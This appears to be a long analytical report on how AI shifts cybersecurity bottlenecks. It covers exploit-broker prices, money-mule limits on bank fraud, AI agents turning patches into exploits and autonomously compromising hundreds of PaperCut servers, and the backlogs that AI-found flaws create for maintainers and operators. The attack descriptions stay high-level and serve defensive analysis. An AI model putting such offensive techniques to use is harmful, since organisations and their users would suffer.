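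The 1% figure is almost no evidence about the most capable attackers. If a state agency finds a flaw, uses it against three people and nobody catches it, the flaw is missing from both the 422 and the 40,000 because nobody has published it. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, acknowledges that its count of 90 zero-days for 2025 may leave some out. Every flaw in that count already has a patch. These statistics would look the same whether an agency was desperately short of new flaws or had many in reserve.

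### What exploits cost

Exploit prices are some indirect evidence about such agencies. Brokers buy zero-day exploits from their developers and resell them, usually to government agencies or their contractors. According to 9to5Mac, the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024 and up to $5 million for Android. It offered $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp and iMessage, up to $3.5 million for Safari and up to $3 million for Chrome. All of these prices were higher than on its previous list, from 2019. A later article by ForkLog gives the same maximum prices for iPhone and Android exploits and adds that exploits now stay useful for less time because Apple and Google update their software faster.

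Most of that money pays for work beyond finding a defect. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* explains that the highest prices are for a chain of exploits that works reliably from a distance, needs no action by the phone's owner, escapes detection and is sold to only one buyer. The paper links the rising prices to better-protected products, which take more time and skill to break into.

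A high price resembles a shadow price, which is the value of having one more unit of a scarce resource. For an agency that has chosen its target and has analysts ready to read the data it collects, one more working exploit may be worth millions of dollars, while one more unproven flaw may be worth very little. An AI system that could find flaws but not turn them into reliable exploits would relieve only part of this shortage. A system that could do both might help the agency less than it would help governments and criminals who previously couldn't afford working exploits.

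Published price lists show offers, though, not completed sales. SecurityWeek reports that another broker, Operation Zero, advertised $20 million when Crowdfense's public maximum was $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive thought its competitors were probably paying more than their lists showed. The lists are good evidence that such exploits are expensive, but much weaker evidence of what buyers actually pay.

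### Getting the money out

Thomas and Martin found stolen bank credentials for accounts holding $10 million offered for $500. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, use this and similar prices to argue that stolen passwords are not the bottleneck in bank fraud.

The Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley start from a US rule called Regulation E, which limits a consumer's liability for a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. Most banks go further and refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any customer could send her own money to a hidden account, claim that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. Banks that promise refunds can't allow this, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. Thefts from businesses documented by the journalist Brian Krebs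 suggest that banks are good at this. In five cases that Florêncio and Herley cite, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of roughly $5 million in fraudulent transfers.

A thief therefore needs a money mule, somebody who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Thieves often recruit mules with what looks like a real job. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing, and the thief's $8,100 comes out of the mule's own money.

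Bank passwords are much easier to steal than money mules are to recruit. One network of infected computers yielded 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Krebs found that most mules handle a single transfer, so using all those passwords would take roughly 300,000 mules. Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Prices also suggest that emptying accounts is the harder step. If thieves sell credentials for at most 5% of what the accounts hold, at least 95% of the value must lie in emptying them, and a thief who could do that would have little reason to sell.

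On this account, the supply of mules limits fraud, so an AI system that stole ten times as many passwords would earn the fraudster nothing extra. A system that recruited mules might earn a great deal, and language models could plausibly help with this because recruiters work by sending convincing messages to strangers. Banks' fraud detection, which Florêncio and Herley name as another possible bottleneck, might then become the limit.

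Krebs disputed Florêncio and Herley's conclusion about who loses money. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), he pointed out that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. But Florêncio and Herley had confined their claims to US consumers, and Krebs's objection does not refute the shortage of mules. They acknowledge a more serious weakness in their argument from prices, which is that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale on these markets, and many of the advertisements may have been fraudulent. The evidence is also some 15 years old.

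Ransomware groups don't need most of the money mules that other fraud requires, because victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency, and banks cannot reverse those payments. But victims can refuse, and Help Net Security reports that 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay. Refusals reduce a group's income but don't cap it. A group that extorts twice as many companies can still expect about twice as many payments, if it has enough people to break in, encrypt and negotiate twice as often.

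### What criminals have used AI for

AI can already do some of that work. According to Help Net Security, attackers use it to write exploits and malware, get help with phishing, and carry out well-documented techniques more efficiently and at larger scale.

That would help a small group that knows what to do but lacks the hours, or a beginner who lacks ordinary skills. It would not help a fraudster who already has more stolen passwords than money mules to move the proceeds. Counting attackers' requests to an AI system cannot distinguish these cases, because a criminal may use AI heavily for a stage that was never limiting the attack. Google's *M-Trends 2026* found that attackers were using AI more, especially in the early stages of an attack, but Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

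### What became cheaper in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the first eight months of the following year, when AI models were much better at this work. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The table gives monthly averages for exploited vulnerabilities, as reported in Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The last row is the total minus the zero-days.

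| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already public and patched | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Attacks on patched flaws nearly tripled. Zero-days rose by more than a third, but much of that rise came from August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. Google's researchers think attackers may find looking for new flaws harder than having AI compare a program's old and new versions, work out what the patch repairs and build an exploit from that. If so, AI has made exploits easier for attackers to build, and finding new flaws has mattered less to them.

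Part of the rise may be due to growth in the number of published vulnerabilities. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that more than 67,000 had been published in 2026 by September, about twice the monthly rate of 2025. If attackers kept exploiting the same small share of published vulnerabilities, they would exploit about twice as many patched flaws, even without using AI themselves. Google's figures can't show how much each explanation contributes.

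Defenders' discoveries can help attackers by sparing them the work of finding flaws. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. After the flaw became public, one group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more groups had joined in within a week. Google regards attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

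AI-found flaws also tend to be more useful to an attacker. Half of those that Google identified let an outsider run commands on the target, compared with 26% of other flaws. Medium-risk flaws were about twice as common among the AI-found ones, but only about 3% of each group were rated above medium. Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers point their AI agents at important systems, so it may be weak evidence of what AI is best at finding.

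Criminals have also begun to use AI to find software flaws. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a way around the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. A criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but errors in how the group set it up probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. AI had given the group a flaw and an exploit of a kind most criminals used to lack, but the group still lacked the competence to use them.

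Choosing targets also takes less human effort now. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign that the security firm Palo Alto Networks analysed in July 2026. The operator sent one instruction and left. When the AI made no progress against its first target, it compared how widely ten other product families were used and chose one as its new target. This saves a ransomware group some labour, but it does little for an agency that wants access to one particular phone.

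### The PaperCut campaign

Schools and companies install PaperCut on their own servers to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker published emergency patches for two flaws. Attackers were already using them, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). Four days later another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started using AI to work on the same flaws. GreyNoise (2026), a company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed this second attacker's work.

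The attacker's AI agents compared the patched and unpatched versions, built and tested an exploit, and listed servers to attack. They took over their first real server, in Australia, just under four hours after the attacker set up an empty workspace. A little over two hours later they had full administrative control of that victim's network. The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

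AI made it easier here to build exploits, select targets and deliver attacks, but not to find the flaws, which were public before the attacker started. How much it helped is uncertain, because nobody knows how long the same attacker would have taken without AI. Mass attacks are not new, since attackers compromised 400 organisations through SharePoint in 2025. The speed of this attack and the amount of work the agents did without a person are more striking than the number of victims.

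In the later stages, the attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. These takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. Some came after delays of several days, which GreyNoise attributes solely to the attacker's failure to follow up. This suggests that the attacker could break in faster than it could deal with the victims. But GreyNoise also says ordinary security measures made a difference, and in at least one case a web firewall stopped the attack. The small number of takeovers could therefore reflect the attacker's limited attention, well-protected networks, or both.

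The attacker also had trouble supervising the agents. They had been told to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in countries on that list, nine of them in South Africa. If a criminal avoids certain countries so as not to attract their police, such mistakes could lead those police to investigate.

GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to somebody else. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut have led to extortion, but there is no record of a payment in this campaign. Gaining access to 440 servers may have been most of the work if the attacker planned to sell that access, but nearly all the work was still to come if it planned to extort the victims itself.

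## What limits the people who write and repair software

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software early access to its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own code. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and counted what happened to the findings. The project is a natural experiment, because finding flaws suddenly became much easier while the people who had to check and repair them stayed much the same. It had no control group, but the counts show where the work piled up.

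Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that progress in software security used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, and is now limited by how fast they can be verified, reported and patched. OpenAI likewise describes defenders as overwhelmed by the number of vulnerabilities found. Both companies sell models that find flaws, so they have a reason to stress how well the models find them and less reason to publicise how few have been repaired. This makes the low patch counts more believable.

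### The counts for May 2026

Anthropic's update of 22 May gives these figures for open-source software.

| | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | All severities |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | Part of the 23,019 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Part of the 6,202 |
| Valid | 1,587 | Part of the 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | Part of the 1,587 |
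| High or critical and reported to maintainers | 530 | A separate count, including about 175 that nobody had checked |
| Patched | 75 | Part of the 530 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for findings straight away. The model rated about 175 of those reports high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the serious flaws reported to them. Dividing those 75 patches by all 23,019 candidates would be misleading, because maintainers had never been told about most of the candidates. The Hacker News (2026) gave higher figures at about the same time, 1,726 valid findings and 97 patches, because it counted flaws of every severity.

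The backlog in checking, reporting and patching flaws was a bigger problem than false alarms. People had not yet checked about 4,450 candidates that the model rated serious, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and 455 reported flaws had no known patch. People confirmed 90.6% of the serious candidates they did check, although they rated many of them less severe than the model had.

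Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. For those projects, faster checking by Anthropic would have lengthened the list of unpatched flaws without leading to more repairs.

### Anthropic's explanations and the later figures

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline, so more patches would follow. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count was probably too low. The reports were also adding to the work of people who were already overloaded.

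If the first reason is right, the number of patches should have caught up by the autumn. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings, last updated on 2 November. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which allows a comparison across all severities.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
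|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

The growth in candidates is approximate, because the November total includes findings by other Claude models. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. But even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The 90-day window therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Unannounced repairs and reports that maintainers rejected may explain some of the rest.

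Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so the steepest drop came between response and finished patch. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Yet outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest may be duplicates or already repaired, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity.

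Outsiders have found problems in the data. Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Until the details are safe to release, the entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint that will let outsiders check later that nobody has altered the finding. Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic said then that it had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. The dashboard listed 421 patches, more than twice as many as the ledger. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which might account for some of the difference, but Garrity also suspected that nobody had reviewed it properly. By either count, people had repaired less than 2% of what the model had found.

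Garrity's comparison of severity ratings casts more doubt on the value of the findings. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In 18 cases the maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. When a flaw sits in a queue for months, somebody else may find it first, which makes reporting it less useful.

The security writer Bruce Schneier had earlier thought it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Secrecy about unpatched flaws is normal, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the findings.

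A low rate of repair is less strange when compared with other programmes. *SoK* collected the share of reports that led to a fix under different arrangements:

| Who sent the reports | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, a team of human researchers | 376 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
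| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent without that review | 3,216 | 5% |

The syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023, before AI models were finding many flaws, so maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unrepaired long before Glasswing. They repaired a much larger share of the reports that came in small, carefully chosen batches, whether people or AI had found the flaws. The programmes differ in their targets and in how serious and how old their findings are, so the table doesn't prove that checking a report makes a maintainer five times as likely to act on it. Anthropic also sends its most serious findings to the outside firms first, which would raise the repair rate for the reports those firms handle even if checking had no effect.

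### What a report costs a volunteer

Popular open-source projects used to receive two or three vulnerability reports a week, and less popular projects received about one a month, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects now receive hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer a maintainer's questions about the flaw they reported, because an AI agent found it for them.

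Vulnerability reports have become more accurate. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Only about 5% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2025 were correct, according to *SoK*, and early in 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for them. By April, Stenberg was saying that the worthless reports had stopped and that he was getting more and more good ones, nearly all of them made with AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

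Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw. AI is also weak at judging whether a defect matters for security, so a report of a real defect may still be wrong about its danger. Once Stenberg's team has confirmed a vulnerability, repairing it is usually quick.

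Curl is therefore limited by verification, whereas the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down needed time to patch. An AI system that attached a perfect patch to every report would help those maintainers a great deal but Stenberg less, because he would still have to work out whether the reported behaviour was a vulnerability.

Vulnerability reports also compete for maintainers' time with their other work. Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, in which maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of submitted code changes were poor or AI-generated. These projects had more reviewers, but also the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers' main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout. AI also helps maintainers review code. Three in four use it to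 vet submissions, and people who use AI say it cuts their review time by more than 40%. But if the time per review falls by 40% while submissions double, a maintainer still spends 20% more time reviewing.

People who find bugs can do more of the work themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 each.

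OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a programme called Patch the Planet, which sends maintainers patches as well as reports. A human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research staff to the work. Trail of Bits published figures on 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and 213 more fixes were waiting for a decision.

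Overall, 23% of these reports had led to a fix, close to Anthropic's rate for reviewed findings. Maintainers had accepted 69% of the fixes submitted, but no one had yet submitted a fix for the other 1,357 reports. If Trail of Bits picked the easiest flaws to patch first, the acceptance rate will fall as it works through the rest. Still, a shortage of people to write patches seems to have held this programme back more than maintainers' reluctance to accept them.

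### Firefox, where finding was the constraint

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience. In February 2026, Anthropic sent it 112 reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced in two weeks. They included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla then began searching its own code, first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

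Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April fixes covered 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found by other means or fixed in other releases. AI also found about two-thirds of those 111, so it found at least four-fifths of the flaws fixed that month.

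With an AI system that was good at finding flaws, Mozilla repaired about 17 times as many in a month as it had been repairing in 2025. If it had already been repairing flaws as fast as it could, the new findings would have gone into a backlog. Mozilla had been limited by how many flaws it found, which is why the AI system helped it so much.

Mozilla had advantages that volunteers lack. Its employees know the code and could drop other work, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also already ran large-scale fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program vast numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and it built its AI system on top of that infrastructure. Each copy of the model searched one file, wrote a test to trigger the suspected flaw, and ran it, which filtered out reports that couldn't be reproduced before engineers spent time on them.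 Other parts of the system removed duplicates and tracked each bug until its fix was released. Mozilla's engineers repeatedly adjusted the system while handling the bugs it found, and they say every project needs a different one.

Mozilla also generally skips the stage of building an exploit to see whether attackers could really use a flaw. If a test shows a certain kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it and goes straight to the repair. A volunteer with one free evening a week doesn't have time to treat every memory error as urgent.

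April's pace may not last, because some of the increase in repairs came from neglecting other work, which a company can't do indefinitely. Mozilla had more capacity to repair flaws than it used in 2025, but it describes long days and warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside.

Other organisations that searched their own code also fixed many flaws. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos. It attributes the speed to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and confidential coordination with the finder. The figure doesn't include the number of companies or the severity of the flaws, so it can't be converted into a rate per team.

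Public vulnerability records support this. *SoK* counted records from January to October 2026 and found that software makers had issued 2.8 times as many for their own products as in the previous year. Annual growth in these records had not exceeded 30% since 2019. Third parties, such as independent researchers, issued only 1.6 times as many as in the previous year. If AI helped both groups equally to find flaws, the difference suggests that it helped most where the finder could also make the repair.

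Established software makers have not become slower either. In a sample of 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to the makers, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter was slower, at 148 days, but it contains only 28 fixed cases. Google's Chrome browser team fixed AI-credited reports in 16 to 26 days, faster than others. These medians include only flaws that were eventually fixed, so they would not reflect a growing number of reports that never led to a fix.

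### Mozilla's case for optimism

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that cheap discovery of software flaws will eventually favour defenders. (The title uses "zero-day" loosely, for flaws that the developers did not know about.) Browser makers have long accepted that they could not eliminate exploits and have tried instead to make them too expensive for most attackers. Fuzzing covers some parts of the code poorly, and finding the flaws it misses has required experts who reason through the source code. Such experts are scarce, which adds to the attacker's traditional advantage, since one expert can spend months looking for a single flaw.

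Mozilla says Mythos Preview is as capable as the best human researchers and has found every category of flaw people can find. If machines can cheaply find whatever an expert could, an attacker gains little by paying an expert for months of work. The model also found nothing that an elite researcher could not have found. Mozilla takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover endless new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in separate parts they could understand. It concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all.

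In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. A volunteer project that can't keep up with its reports already fails to meet the first condition.

The claim that flaws will run out is harder to judge. Older research is mixed. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had fewer new flaws after years of auditing. Where *SoK* could date the vulnerable code, it found no sign of exhaustion by October 2026. Mozilla admits that it hasn't found all of Firefox's flaws. It also warns that if AI writes more of the code, software may become too complex for people to understand, and the number of flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them.

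Developers can also reduce repair work by removing the conditions that make a whole class of flaws possible, as Mozilla did. Researchers had escaped Firefox's isolation of web pages several times by tampering with objects that more privileged parts of the browser relied on. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects by default, rather than patching each case. It later found in its logs that the AI had tried this route many times and failed. Google did something similar by writing new Android code in languages that prevent memory errors. *SoK* reports that such errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Changes like these take a lot of engineering, but they leave developers with fewer reports to verify and fewer patches to write.

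### The cost of an accepted repair

In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro divide the cost of defensive work into five parts.

| Part of the cost | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Running the model and its tools | Number of runs |
| Validating | Reproducing reports, removing duplicates | Every candidate, true or false |
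| Proving impact | Showing what an attacker could do | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Packaging | Writing tests, a draft patch and an explanation | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Review | Setting priorities, checking and releasing the repair | Confirmed vulnerabilities |

When a maintainer doesn't require proof of impact, the cost of an accepted repair is:

(generating + validating + packaging + review) / (candidates × share confirmed)

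Mozilla accepted 22 of the 112 Firefox reports from February as vulnerabilities (19.6%), so its staff had to read about five reports for each one. Nobody published what the campaign cost. The paper assumes that validating a report takes an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Validation would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, or roughly $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. If running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, generating the reports would add $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability, so checking the findings could easily have cost more than producing them.

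This hypothetical example includes the later stages. Suppose generation cost $10,000, each report took one hour to validate, and packaging and review together took ten hours for each accepted vulnerability, with all labour at $150 an hour. The total would be $59,800, or about $2,700 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. A model that generated findings for free would cut the total by 17%, while one that halved the human hours would cut it by 42%, even if its findings were no better.

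The 19.6% figure understates the quality of the reports. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, 22 of which were security flaws. Most of the other reports therefore described real defects. Those repairs were worth making for someone who wants a more reliable browser, but they are a distraction for a volunteer who has time only for dangerous flaws.

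Who pays matters as much as the total cost. A company that scans its own code pays for all five parts, so it has a reason to stop generating findings when it can't afford to validate them. An outsider who scans someone else's project pays for generation and leaves much of the rest to the maintainer. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro point out that maintainers often do this work on nights and weekends, and that time never appears on an invoice. The outsider can therefore keep sending reports long after they stop being worth the maintainer's time.

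### AI that verifies and repairs

If AI could verify and patch flaws as well as it finds them, the shortage might be temporary. Patching is also the skill most likely to favour defenders. *SoK* compares finding flaws, validating them, patching them and validating patches, and describes only patching as primarily defensive.

Much of the early evidence came from competitions. By 2025, automated systems could find and patch flaws in open-source software in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. But the organisers had planted flaws in the code, so *SoK* treats the results as benchmark evidence. A maintainer who receives a new report has to work out what a correct patch must change, which the organisers already knew for the flaws they planted.

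By October 2025, Google's AI system CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. *SoK* concludes that AI agents could by then find, validate and patch real vulnerabilities without human help, and that most of the patches worked. It also calls repair the least measured part of the work. A count such as 72 accepted fixes doesn't show how many patches maintainers rejected or how much time they spent deciding.

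On a benchmark made from real published vulnerabilities, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, fixed 80%, and two OpenAI models fixed 81% to 84%. Passing a benchmark is still easier than satisfying a maintainer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had already passed an automated test, mixed with patches written by people. The maintainers did not know which were which, and they would not have accepted many of the AI patches. These patches repaired ordinary bugs, and newer models may do better, but maintainers still need to review patches that pass the tests.

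Human patches are also imperfect. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. Reviewed AI patches should therefore be compared with human ones on failure rate and total effort, but published figures rarely allow this.

The best results come from a single company. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the company's effort to find and repair flaws across more than 100 of its service areas. AI agents merged duplicate reports, which made up 37% of the findings. They then tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the affected system, and succeeded for 19.5% of findings. After this test, 0.81% of the results were false positives. Agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI later reversed 0.53% of them.

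A low reversal rate shows that few patches caused trouble that anyone noticed. It is weaker evidence that each patch removed the whole vulnerability, since an incomplete repair may cause no trouble until an attacker finds the gap. But verification and patch-writing had clearly become much less work for OpenAI than they are for a volunteer who does them by hand.

Even so, OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people, and new constraints appeared as the agents took over the work that had caused the old ones. To test a flaw, an agent needs a working copy of the system with the right settings and connected services, and preparing these copies began to delay validation. The agents also had to find out which team owned each affected system. After OpenAI improved its records, teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments. A company can order its staff to build test environments and name an owner for every service,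 but a finder who scans 1,000 unrelated projects has to prepare a separate environment for each and may find that some have nobody in charge.

Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting and repairing them and deploying the patches. OpenAI's experience suggests that deployment needs separate attention. When OpenAI checked its own systems, it found that some patches its engineers had accepted into the code were not yet running on all the machines that needed them.

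## What limits the organisations that run software

OpenAI could tell its own staff to finish installing its own patches, but most operators get patches from companies they don't control, for software they may have forgotten they run. They also have to fit the patching around their organisation's main work.

### From release to installation

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, divides patching into identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches. An operator that can't risk breaking a system also has to test each patch and schedule downtime. The table follows PHP's October 2026 patch through an imaginary hospital group and shows what would probably run short at each step.

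| Step | What the hospital group does | What runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the patch applies | Match the announcement to the software it uses | Knowledge |
| Find every affected machine | Search its servers, including old and forgotten ones | Knowledge |
| Decide what to patch first | Compare this patch with all the others waiting | Staff time |
| Test | Run the appointment system on a patched copy | Staff time |
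| Schedule downtime | Agree with the clinics when appointments can stop | Permission |
| Install | Update and restart each server | The ability to stop a machine |
| Check | Confirm that every server runs the new version and still works | Staff time |

Equifax, a US credit reporting company, failed at the second step in 2017. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recounts, a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, became public on 6 March, and the US government warned Equifax about it. Staff began patching immediately and finished within days, but missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers began exploiting the flaw there on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans.

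Equifax had the patch and people to install it, but it lacked a complete list of its software because its policy relied on employees knowing which versions ran where. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools, and the company had not acted on it. The missing knowledge therefore resulted partly from a management decision.

Software inventories have also become harder to keep. HealthITSecurity's *NIST Highlights Enterprise Patch Management in Latest Guidance* explains that organisations now have a great many programs installed on machines that change often and are spread across many places.

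Preparing a patch usually takes longer than the downtime needed to install it. *REFN* (2025), a paper on using AI to protect unpatched devices, compared its system with ten administrators who wrote patches or network filters by hand. With manual patching or patch management software, a fix took at least 4 days and 22 hours on average to reach a device, but the restart took the device out of service for only a few minutes. The administrators' work on a server with a flaw in Log4j, a common logging component, would include preparing patches, testing their compatibility, and redeploying the server.

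In a real hospital they would also need the consent of the people who use the server. NIST's *Final Publications on Enterprise Patch Management Released* (2022) notes that an organisation's business managers and security staff often disagree about how valuable and urgent patching is. The disagreement is understandable, because a clinic manager who agrees to a restart on Tuesday loses an hour of appointments that day, while the attack it guards against might never come.

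### More to patch, and slower patching

The most useful statistics on patching come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose data end in October 2025. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue. The first row of the table comes from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* and the others from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*.

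| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV entries an organisation had to patch (median) | 11 | 16 |
| Share of KEV entries fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Time to full patching (median) | 32 days | 43 days |

An organisation with the median number of entries and the overall success rate would have fully patched about four in each year, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about 4.2. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but it matches the minimum rule, which predicts that an operator already working at capacity will finish the same number of patches when it receives more. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security draws a similar conclusion in *Security Stagflation*, comparing the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stagnates.

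Organisations had started patching most of the entries they didn't finish. According to Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), the share left entirely unpatched was 16% in 2025, up from 12%. That leaves 58% that organisations had patched on some machines but not others. The vulnerability behind the 2017 Equifax breach would have been in this group.

The capacity explanation looks weaker in data from Qualys, a company that sells patching tools and gave Verizon more than a billion records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each instance of a KEV vulnerability separately, so a flaw on 1,000 machines counts 1,000 times. The median instance took nine days to repair, the same as before. Full patching takes much longer because it is complete only when the organisation has repaired its last machine.

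Abbasi argues that defenders have reached a structural limit that more staff, tools and procedures cannot overcome, but his figures appear to support a weaker claim. He recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells.

| | First year of the data | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances to repair | 68.7 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | about 45% | 27% | 35% |
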